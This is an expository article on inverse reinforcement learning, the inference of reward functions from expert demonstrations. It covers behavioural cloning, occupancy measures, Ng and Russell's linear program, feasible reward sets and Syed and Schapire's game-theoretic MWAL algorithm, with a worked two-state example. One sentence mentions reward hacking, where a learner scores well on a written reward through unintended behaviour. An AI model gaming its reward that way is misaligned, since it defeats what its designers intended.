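# Inverse reinforcement learning: classical objectives, adversarial imitation and why gradient methods are the default

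## The problem, its terms and a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations by an expert, human or machine. The output is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, chosen so that the expert's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect high numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes one early success, in which researchers fitted a reward function over 24 features to an expert pilot's helicopter flights and then used it to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Other teams have used IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians.

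Most work in the field describes the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution over states, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on earlier states or actions. In IRL, r is unknown, but everything else may be known.

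A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and π_E is the expert's policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions; a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The return of a policy is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

Rewards may also depend on the action, but this changes nothing important below. Some papers instead minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped.

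A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, *stay* and *move*. The discount factor is γ = 0.5, and every run starts in A. The expert moves to B at once and stays there. If the reward is x in A and y in B, the expert's discounted rewards are x, y/2, y/4 and so on, for a return of x + y.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's demonstrated actions without using a reward. It is ordinary supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct label. It needs no further contact with the environment, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the dominant approach to imitation from recorded data.

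The weakness of cloning is that a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, over a task of T steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. The clone has T chances to make a first mistake, after which it may enter states that no demonstration covers and err at every remaining step. The expected loss can therefore approach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is a loss of up to 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step.

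Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic bound is tight, because a clone's loss does grow that fast on some problems. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The loss then grows only linearly with T, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little additional loss. DAgger requires the expert to stay available throughout training.

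How much cloning suffers without such help depends on the setting. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the horizon (the task's length) if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy at every time step. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, error relative to the total reward available did not increase with task length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate without further assumptions, even one that queries the expert. The two results are consistent because using one policy throughout is such an assumption. If the learner may need a separate rule for each step, the quadratic rate returns.

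Imitation errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot applies. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. On a test system designed to produce this difficulty, using random noise as the actions eventually did better than every policy they had trained on the demonstrations. Policies that commit to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and in theory, demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also reduce it.

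IRL can avoid compounding error by running the learner in the environment and correcting it when it drifts to places the expert does not go. Learning a reward without that step gives no such protection, because the lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including IRL without further interaction. Ho and Ermon (2016) argue in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that compounding error is not an issue for IRL because the learned function ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single decisions, but the lower bound shows that this is not enough without interaction.

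### What a reward adds

Even a perfect clone is reliable only in the environment where the expert acted. Suppose the two-state world changes so that *move* leaves the agent where it is and *stay* switches states. The clone still chooses *move* in A, so it never leaves. A reward with y greater than x still makes B the better state, and a learner trained on it in the changed world will reach B. Arora and Doshi make the same argument about noise, saying that a slight change in the transition probabilities can ruin a learned policy while the reward remains usable. Abbeel and Ng (2004) make the more general claim in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

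A reward can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. A bad guess can also do harm. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn of reward hacking, where a learner scores well on the written reward through behaviour that its designer did not want.

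Recent evidence from language models suggests that an inferred reward can improve on copying alone. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, is a form of behavioural cloning. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used 4,000 demonstrations to fit a reward over eight features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. A model fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained on this reward beat the original model in 85.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 79.0% for fine-tuning alone and 72.1% for training on the reward alone, so with this much data the reward helped when added to copying but was worse than copying when used by itself. With 500 demonstrations, the reward alone did better than fine-tuning alone, at 64.6% against 57.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

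### Return as a count of visits

The return is an expectation over endless random trajectories, which makes it awkward to handle. A change of bookkeeping turns it into a plain sum. The occupancy measure ρ(s) of a policy is the expected number of visits it makes to state s, with a visit at time t counting γᵗ:

ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

At time t the policy collects on average Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over time and gather the terms that belong to each state, and the result is

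J(π, r) = Σₛ ρ(s) r(s)

Return is therefore separately linear in the visits and in the rewards. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, this form no longer shows the step-by-step structure of the return. That structure is now in the constraints on ρ, which require the visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself.

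In the example, the expert visits A once, with weight 1, and then stays in B, with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1. Its discounted visits to A and B are therefore (1, 1). Suppose a learner leaves A with probability one half at each step and then stays in B. Its chance of still being in A halves at each step, and so does the discount weight, so its discounted visits to A are 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33. Discounted visits always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, so its visits to B are about 0.67.

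| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: move to B, then stay | 1 | 1 | x + y |
| Learner: leave A with probability ½, then stay in B | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33x + 0.67y |
| Stay in A for ever | 2 | 0 | 2x |

Counting visits to state-action pairs loses no information about the policy. Ho and Ermon use the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy with fixed action probabilities in each state. The probability of an action in a state is the discounted visits to that pair divided by the discounted visits to the state. The learner makes 0.67 discounted visits to "A, then move" and 1.33 to A, so it moves from A with probability one half. The division is undefined for a state that the policy never reaches, but what the policy would do there has no effect on its return.

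Large problems have too many states to count one by one. Abbeel and Ng instead describe each state by a short list of hand-chosen features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w·φ(s). The feature expectations μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the policy's path. They too can be read off the visits, since μ(π) = Σₛ ρ(s) φ(s), and return is linear in them:

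J(π, r) = w·μ(π)

If each state has its own indicator feature, μ equals ρ, but with fewer features, two policies with different ρ can have the same μ. Abbeel and Ng show that if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, their returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance even if the true weights are unknown. If the features cannot represent the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error.

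Linearity also means that if a coin toss at the start of a run decides which of two policies to follow throughout, the expected visits are the average of the two policies' expected visits, weighted by the probability of choosing each. For example, following the expert with probability two thirds and staying in A for ever with probability one third gives expected visits of (1.33, 0.67), the same as the learner's. Averages of achievable visits are therefore always achievable, and several of the methods rely on this.

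### The shared objective

The imitation gap is the amount by which the expert outscores the learner under a reward r, J(π_E, r) − J(π, r). In the example it is the difference between the first two returns in the table:

(x + y) − (1.33x + 0.67y) = (y − x)/3

If B is worth more than A, the hesitant learner does worse than the expert. If A is worth more, the gap is negative and the learner does better.

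The learner wants a small gap, but nobody has told it r. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, write the classical answer as a contest over the gap:

max over r of min over π of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

The reward player picks a reward to widen the gap, and the policy player picks a policy to narrow it. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat a large family of imitation methods as games of this kind.

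For a fixed r, the inner minimum is at most zero, because the policy player can choose π_E itself, which makes the gap exactly zero. The minimum is negative if some policy earns more than the expert under r. It is therefore zero exactly when the expert is optimal for r. Since zero is the largest possible value, the outer maximisation selects rewards that attain it.

In the two-state world, when y ≥ x, no policy beats the expert, because every run must begin with one full visit to A, so the inner value is 0. When x > y, the policy player's best response (its optimal choice against that reward) is to stay in A for ever, and the inner value is y − x, which is negative. So every reward with y ≥ x solves the problem, including x = y = 0, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this surplus of solutions as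 the central difficulty of IRL.

Against the hesitant learner, the reward player can keep widening the gap by raising y and lowering x, so practical methods must limit or penalise the rewards. If x and y must both lie between −1 and 1, the reward player chooses x = −1 and y = 1, which gives a gap of 2/3. The learner's best response to that reward is to do what the expert does. Under suitable limits of this kind, the two sides can choose in either order without changing the value, by the minimax theorem. Syed and Schapire built their 2007 method on this theorem.

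Most methods approach such a solution in small steps and need gradients to do so. The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, or parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the function's value changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. An objective is differentiable in its parameters if these slopes exist and together closely approximate the effect of any sufficiently small change in the parameters.

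Give the learner one parameter p, its probability of moving out of A, and let it stay in B afterwards as before. The gap becomes

(y − x)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

At p = ½ the gap's slope is 1/3 in y and −1/3 in x, which are the expert's visits to each state minus the learner's. Its slope in p is −0.89(y − x). If B is worth more than A, raising p narrows the gap, which reaches zero at p = 1. Return is linear in ρ, but the visits, 2/(1 + p) to A and 2p/(1 + p) to B, are nonlinear in p, so return is not linear in the parameters that a learner adjusts.

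## Ng and Russell (2000): which rewards make the expert optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and every transition probability but not the reward. It gives an exact test of whether a reward makes the expert optimal. Many rewards pass, including useless ones, so the paper adds a rule for choosing among them and formulates the choice as a linear program. The objective and constraints of a linear program are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard solvers find a global optimum. Two further algorithms handle problems with too many states to list and experts whose policy the learner sees only through sample trajectories.

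### The condition for optimality

The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. For each action a, row s of the matrix P_a gives the probability of each next state after taking a in state s. The expert is deterministic, and Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that its choice in every state is called a₁, which may be a different physical action in different states. P_a₁ therefore gives the expert's transition probabilities.

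Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward that the expert collects from state s onwards. It equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For all states at once,

V = R + γ P_a₁ V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its row for state s lists the expert's discounted visits to each state when it starts in s. For each starting state, the equation gives the expert's return as the sum over states of discounted visits times reward.

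By the Bellman optimality condition, a policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. If the expert takes some other action a once, in any state, and then goes back to its policy, it must not gain:

R(s) + γ (P_a₁V)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ (P_aV)(s)

R(s) is the same on both sides, because the reward does not depend on the action, so it cancels. Dividing by γ leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, and substituting for V gives the theorem:

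(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁

The inequality must hold in every entry, meaning in every state. The inverse turns rewards into long-run values, and the difference of matrices compares where the expert's action leads with where action *a* leads. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*) and Cevher (2020, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) both derive the theorem this way.

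In the two-state world, a₁ means *move* in A and *stay* in B. From either state, a₁ leads to B and the other action leads to A. The expert's value is x + y from A and 2y from B, so both states give the same inequality, 2y − (x + y) ≥ 0, or y ≥ x.

If every state has the same reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ). Each row of P_a sums to 1, so every entry of P_aV is also c/(1 − γ) for every action a, and the left-hand side of the condition is zero. Every constant reward, including zero, therefore satisfies it. This is true for any expert in any environment, so a learner could find these solutions without seeing any demonstrations.

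Other duplicates are harder to spot than constant rewards. Cevher points to a result from the theory of reward shaping. If we assign any number ψ(s) to each state and add γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, the new reward ranks all policies in the same order as the old one, though the two may look nothing alike. The order is preserved because the added terms cancel in the discounted sum along a trajectory, except for −ψ(s₀), which no policy can change. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the order.

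### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell narrow the field with what they call "natural heuristics". They prefer a reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, added up over all states. Doubling a reward doubles its margins, so they bound every entry by a fixed number Rmax. They also subtract a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The full problem is to maximise

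Σₛ minₐ [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where the minimum runs over all actions other than a₁. The constraints are the optimality condition and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax.

Minima and absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick replaces them with extra unknowns and linear inequalities. Each state gets an unknown tₛ that may not exceed any of the differences inside the minimum, and the sum of the tₛ replaces the sum of the minima in the objective. Maximising then pushes each tₛ up to the smallest difference, which is the minimum. The absolute values can be replaced in the same way. Zhu and colleagues count 2mk inequalities for m states and k actions, not including any needed for the absolute values.

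For the two-state world, the problem is to maximise

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|)

with y ≥ x and both numbers between −Rmax and Rmax. Each unit added to y widens the margins by 2 and costs λ, and so does each unit taken off x once x is negative. If λ is below 2, both changes pay all the way to the bounds, and the answer is x = −Rmax, y = Rmax. If λ is above 2, neither change pays and the answer is zero. There is nothing in between, except that at exactly λ = 2 all rewards with x ≤ 0 ≤ y tie.

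Very little of this answer comes from the expert, whose demonstration implies only that B is worth at least as much as A. The size of the rewards comes from Rmax, and the two rewards are equal and opposite only because the bounds are symmetric around zero. With bounds of 0 and Rmax, which Zhu and colleagues allow when there is reason to think rewards are never negative, the answer for λ below 2 would be (0, Rmax). They also derive a formula for the critical λ above which the zero reward is always a solution, which is 2 here. They suggest setting λ just below that value to get the simplest nontrivial reward. In the two-state world this still gives (−Rmax, Rmax), the largest reward the bounds permit.

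In so small a world the arbitrariness does no harm. Discounted visits always total 2, so return is 2x plus (y − x) times the visits to B, and every reward with y > x ranks all policies alike. With more states the heuristic can matter. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, chooses one of three destinations B, C and D, and stays there for ever, again with γ = 0.5. The expert goes to B. Each destination is worth twice its reward, so the objective is

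2b − 2 max(c, d) − λ(|b| + |c| + |d|)

where b, c and d are the three rewards. The reward at the fork affects no comparison, so any positive λ sets it to zero.

| λ | Reward in B | Reward in C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Rmax | −Rmax |
| Between 1 and 2 | Rmax | 0 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 0 |

The expert may find C nearly as good as B, and D extremely bad, but its behaviour and the table would be the same. If B later becomes unreachable, a learner with any of these rewards has no reason to prefer C to D, even though transfer to changed circumstances was a main argument for learning a reward.

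### Features and sampled trajectories

The program needs a list of all states, which is impossible when positions or speeds are continuous. The second algorithm in the 2000 paper therefore uses a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, w·φ(s), as the reward. Values are then linear in the weights, so the optimality condition is still a set of linear inequalities, now in w.

A set of inequalities must hold at each of infinitely many states, and the features may be too crude to express any reward, apart from a trivial one, that makes the expert optimal. Ng and Russell therefore impose the inequalities only at a sample of states and penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

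The third algorithm drops the assumption that the learner knows the expert's policy. It needs trajectories from the expert and some way of running other policies in the same environment, but no transition probabilities. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the procedure, which keeps a growing list of candidate policies and begins with a random one:

1. Run the candidates many times, and average the discounted total of each feature for each of them and for the expert. Any choice of weights then gives an estimated return for every policy.
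2. Solve a linear program for the weights, within bounds, that make the expert outscore the candidates by as much as possible.
3. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Add that policy to the list and repeat.

If the first candidate in the two-state world is the hesitant learner, one round is enough. The linear program picks the lowest allowed x and the highest allowed y. The best policy for that reward is the expert's own, so no later round can separate the two policies. In larger problems, every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the estimates need many runs.

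This loop is the closest the paper comes to a game between a reward player and a policy player. The paper gives constraints and linear programs, which later authors interpret as a max-min problem. Sapora and colleagues, for example, credit the objective "max over r of min over π" jointly to Ng and Russell and to Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper. The two formulations admit nearly the same rewards. However, the matrix condition requires the expert to act optimally in every state, while the game depends only on the return from the starting distribution, so the expert's actions in states it never reaches have no effect. All qualifying rewards also have value zero in the game, whereas the linear program ranks them by margin and size.

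### What the experiments recovered

Ng and Russell first tested their method on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right square, which holds the only reward and ends the run. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Ng and Russell gave their program the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. Their plots, reproduced in The Gradient, show that the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 reimplemented this set-up and obtained a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

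The second test was the mountain-car task, in which a weak car at the bottom of a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Position and speed are continuous, so this task needs the version of the method that uses features. The true reward was −1 per step until the car reached the top. The estimated reward, which depended on position alone, captured the main structure of the true one.

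These problems are small and have simple true rewards, and the penalty on size favours simple rewards. Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 16 by 16 grid with modern software. They supplied the exact policy and transition probabilities, and set λ to 2 and Rmax to 100. The solver took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means they are equal up to scale and a random reward would score about 0.

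The best policy under the recovered reward chose the same action as the expert in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal for any reward the program returns, so in the other 6% the two actions must be equally good under that reward, apart from rounding errors. A learner can therefore act differently from the expert in those states and still earn as much of the recovered reward.

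### Estimating every compatible reward

Since the selection rule does so much of the work, some researchers have given up selecting. They estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal, and leave the choice among its members for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit description of this set. With discounting, and with rewards that may depend on the action, it reads

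r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − L(s, a)

Here V is any list of numbers, one per state, and the expectation is over the next state s′. L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The V terms are the shaping freedom again, so the expert's choices constrain only L. In the two-state world, if the reward in A is x for both actions, the loss from staying there is (y − x)/2. This loss can't be negative, so y ≥ x, as before.

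Metelli and colleagues stress that, for an optimal expert, it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action, not with what probability. Models that treat the expert as random can also learn from how often it takes each action.

The 2023 paper also gave the first lower bound on how much data the set requires. The setting is a task of H steps with S states and A actions, in which the learner may query both the environment and the expert in any state. To estimate the set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

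(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

Doubling the horizon requires eight times the data, and when there are many states, the requirement grows with S². Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is nearly exact. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli observed that no existing algorithm for estimating the set of rewards that make the expert optimal could handle large state spaces, so they turned to problems with a linear structure.

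Metelli and colleagues prove that if rewards may vary freely with state, action and time, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities changes the feasible set only a little. This fails when rewards depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell assume. In the counterexample, the expert's action leads to one state with probability just above one half, and to another state otherwise. The expert's choice implies that the first state is worth at least as much as the second. If the learner's estimate of that probability falls just below one half, the same choice implies the opposite. However small the error, the true and estimated feasible sets stay a fixed distance apart. Requiring every alternative action to be worse by some minimum margin causes the same problem.

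### Demonstrators who are not optimal

This analysis assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, and according to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem. If an expert pursues one goal and then a conflicting one, there may be no informative reward that makes both behaviours optimal. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated snake on a 48 by 48 grid that chases a reward, which moves to a new square each time the snake reaches it. They split the trajectory of 2,022 actions at the reward's 48 moves and solved a separate program for each part, with constraints only on the states visited in that part. In every part, the highest estimated reward was on the true square. They supplied the time of each change, which an observer of a real animal would have to estimate.

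Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax the optimality condition. They assume several imperfect demonstrators, each with an upper bound ε on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its bound. The hesitant learner in the two-state world can serve as a demonstrator with ε = 0.3. If B is the better state, the learner falls short by (y − x)/3, so y − x is at most 0.9. If A is better, it falls short of the return from staying there by 2(x − y)/3, so x − y is at most 0.45. This one demonstrator therefore doesn't determine which state is better, but it limits how much better either can be. Each further demonstrator adds constraints, so the feasible set can shrink but not grow.

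Their main theorem gives conditions under which the set shrinks to the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. The method requires that, for every misleading reward, some demonstrator behaves in a way that rules it out.

To test this, Kim and colleagues placed 20 teleporters in a 20 by 20 grid and gave each demonstrator knowledge of only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward, so zero is a perfect score. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. They also tested a maximum entropy baseline, which fits a single reward to the pooled data, assuming that better behaviour is more probable. Its shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it rewarded behaviour for being common even though common behaviour among these demonstrators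 was often wrong.

Constant rewards remain feasible even here, because they make every policy optimal and so satisfy any bound on shortfall. Kim and colleagues therefore still need a selection rule, and they choose the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over that of a deliberately poor baseline policy. Another weakness is that the bounds ε may be unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues advise starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

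The same approach worked on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

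## Syed and Schapire (2007): learning from an expert as a two-player game

Ng and Russell's third algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and finding the best policy for it. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but changed the goal to finding a policy that scores about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, whether or not they recovered that reward. In 2007 Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* recast the problem as a two-player game. Their method has a much smaller upper bound on the number of rounds than Abbeel and Ng's, and it can learn a policy that outscores the expert.

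### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng use k features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their guarantee that close feature expectations mean close returns takes one line to prove. With μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and ‖·‖ for the ordinary length of a vector, the learner and the expert differ in return by

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

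The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has length at most 1. The right-hand side no longer contains the weights, so the bound holds for all such weights.

The first of their two algorithms, the max-margin method, changes Ng and Russell's loop in two ways. It chooses weights of length at most 1 that make the expert outscore every policy on the list by the widest margin, and it stops once that margin is ε or less. The limit on length makes choosing the weights a quadratic program instead of Ng and Russell's linear one. The calculation is the same as training a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between two groups of points. Here the groups are the expert's point and the points of all the learner's policies.

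When the loop stops, for any given weights, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert, but which one depends on the weights. A person can inspect the list and choose a policy, or another quadratic program can find the mix of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to μ_E. The learner then draws one policy from this mix at the start of each run.

The projection method needs no quadratic programming. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mix, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. After finding the best policy for those weights, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

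Suppose the hesitant learner in the two-state world is now the expert, and there is one feature for being in each state. The expert's feature expectations are (1.33, 0.67). If the method starts from the policy that stays in A forever, at (2, 0), the first weights are (−0.67, 0.67), and the best policy for them moves to B at once, at (1, 1). The expert's point lies on the line between these two, so the method stops with a mix that moves at once with probability two thirds and never moves with probability one third. This mix earns the same reward as the expert for any x and y, so if B is the better state, it falls as far short of the best policy as the expert does.

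Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. In the projection method, the weights shrink towards zero as the match improves, and in the example they end at exactly (0, 0).

To test the approach, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. For each style, they ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the learned policy was in collision about 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the human driver, and the weight on collisions was positive.

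### A game over the weights

As the dangerous styles show, a learner that matches the expert performs almost the same as the expert, even when the expert performs badly. Syed and Schapire made it possible for the learner to do better than the expert by slightly changing the assumptions. They let features range from −1 to 1 and required w to be a probability vector, meaning that its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. This assumes that, other things being equal, more of any feature is never worse, so features such as collisions must enter with their signs reversed.

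The learner then looks for the policy that does best, relative to the expert, under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The quantity in brackets is the negative of the imitation gap, so the policy player now maximises and the reward player minimises. One player's gain is the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game with value v*.

Here ψ is a mixed policy, a probability distribution from which the learner draws one deterministic policy for each run. This is a matrix game with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, where each entry is that policy's lead over the expert on that feature. The matrix is too large to write out, because even a 10 by 10 grid with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem still applies, because mixing makes the payoff linear in each player's choice,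 so the game has the same value whichever player commits first.

The value v* is never negative. If the reward player commits first to any w, the policy player can respond with a deterministic policy that is optimal for that reward. This policy earns at least as much as the expert, so the payoff is at least zero. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same when the policy player commits first, so a single mixed policy does at least as well as the expert under every permitted reward.

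The same change of order shows when the learner can beat the expert. The value is positive exactly when, for every permitted w, some policy beats the expert, which in Ng and Russell's terms means that no permitted reward makes the expert optimal. In the hesitant expert example, suppose the designer knows that B is good and uses "in B" as the only feature. Then the only possible weight is 1, the best policy moves at once, and v* is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

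### The algorithm, line by line

Syed and Schapire solve the game with Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), which adapts a general game-playing algorithm by Freund and Schapire. Its inputs are the features, an estimate of μ_E averaged over demonstrations, a number of rounds T, and a description of the environment without its reward.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number slightly below 1 that controls the size of the steps.
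2. Define a score for each feature i, G(i, μ) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals ½ when the learner is level with the expert.
3. Give every feature a raw weight W(i) = 1.
4. At the start of each round, divide the raw weights by their sum to get the probability vector w.
5. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
6. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ.
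7. Multiply each W(i) by β raised to the power G(i, μ), and begin the next round.
8. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each of the T policies probability 1/T.

Since β is below 1, line 7 reduces every raw weight, and it makes the largest reductions for features on which the learner is furthest ahead of the expert. After the division in line 4, the features on which the learner is behind have gained weight, so improving on them now adds more to the next policy's reward. With 10 features and 1,040 rounds, β is about 0.94, so no raw weight falls by more than about 6% in a round.

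Line 7 is a gradient step. For a fixed policy, the payoff is w·g, where g = μ(ψ) − μ_E lists the learner's lead over the expert on each feature. The payoff is linear in w, so its gradient with respect to w is g. Computing this gradient doesn't require differentiating the environment or the policy.

Ordinary gradient descent with step size η chooses the new weights w′ that minimise

η w′·g + ½ ‖w′ − w‖²

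where the second term penalises large moves. If the penalty is instead the relative entropy Σᵢ w′(i) ln(w′(i)/w(i)), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the minimum over probability vectors is

w′(i) ∝ w(i) exp(−η g(i))

This is MWAL's update, with η = (1 − γ) ln(1/β)/4. The constant 2 in the score affects all features equally, so it cancels in the division. Mirror descent is gradient descent with a substitute measure of distance, and *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) describes MWAL's reward player in these terms. Relative entropy suits the problem because the weights stay positive and keep summing to 1.

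In line 5, the policy player computes a best response instead of taking a gradient step. Any planner that works for a known reward, such as value iteration, can find this response. The method therefore works even if return is not a smooth function of the policy's parameters, or if the policy has no parameters. If the planner falls slightly short of the optimum, or line 6 uses estimates, the errors add to the final shortfall but don't grow from round to round.

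### How many rounds and demonstrations

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return is at least the expert's plus v* minus a chosen tolerance ε. The number of rounds must be at least

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2 (ε′(1 − γ))²)

where ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after allowing for errors in planning, estimation and the features. With ε′(1 − γ) = 0.1, 10 features need about 1,040 rounds and 1,000 features about 3,110.

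Abbeel and Ng's bound for their two algorithms is of the order of

k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(k/(ε(1 − γ)))

At the same accuracy of 0.1, going from 10 to 1,000 features multiplies this bound by 200 but only triples MWAL's. Each round takes about the same amount of computation in either method, since nearly all of it goes into finding an optimal policy and computing its feature expectations. Both bounds are worst-case, and far fewer rounds can be enough in practice. With 15 features, each of the five driving styles took 30 rounds.

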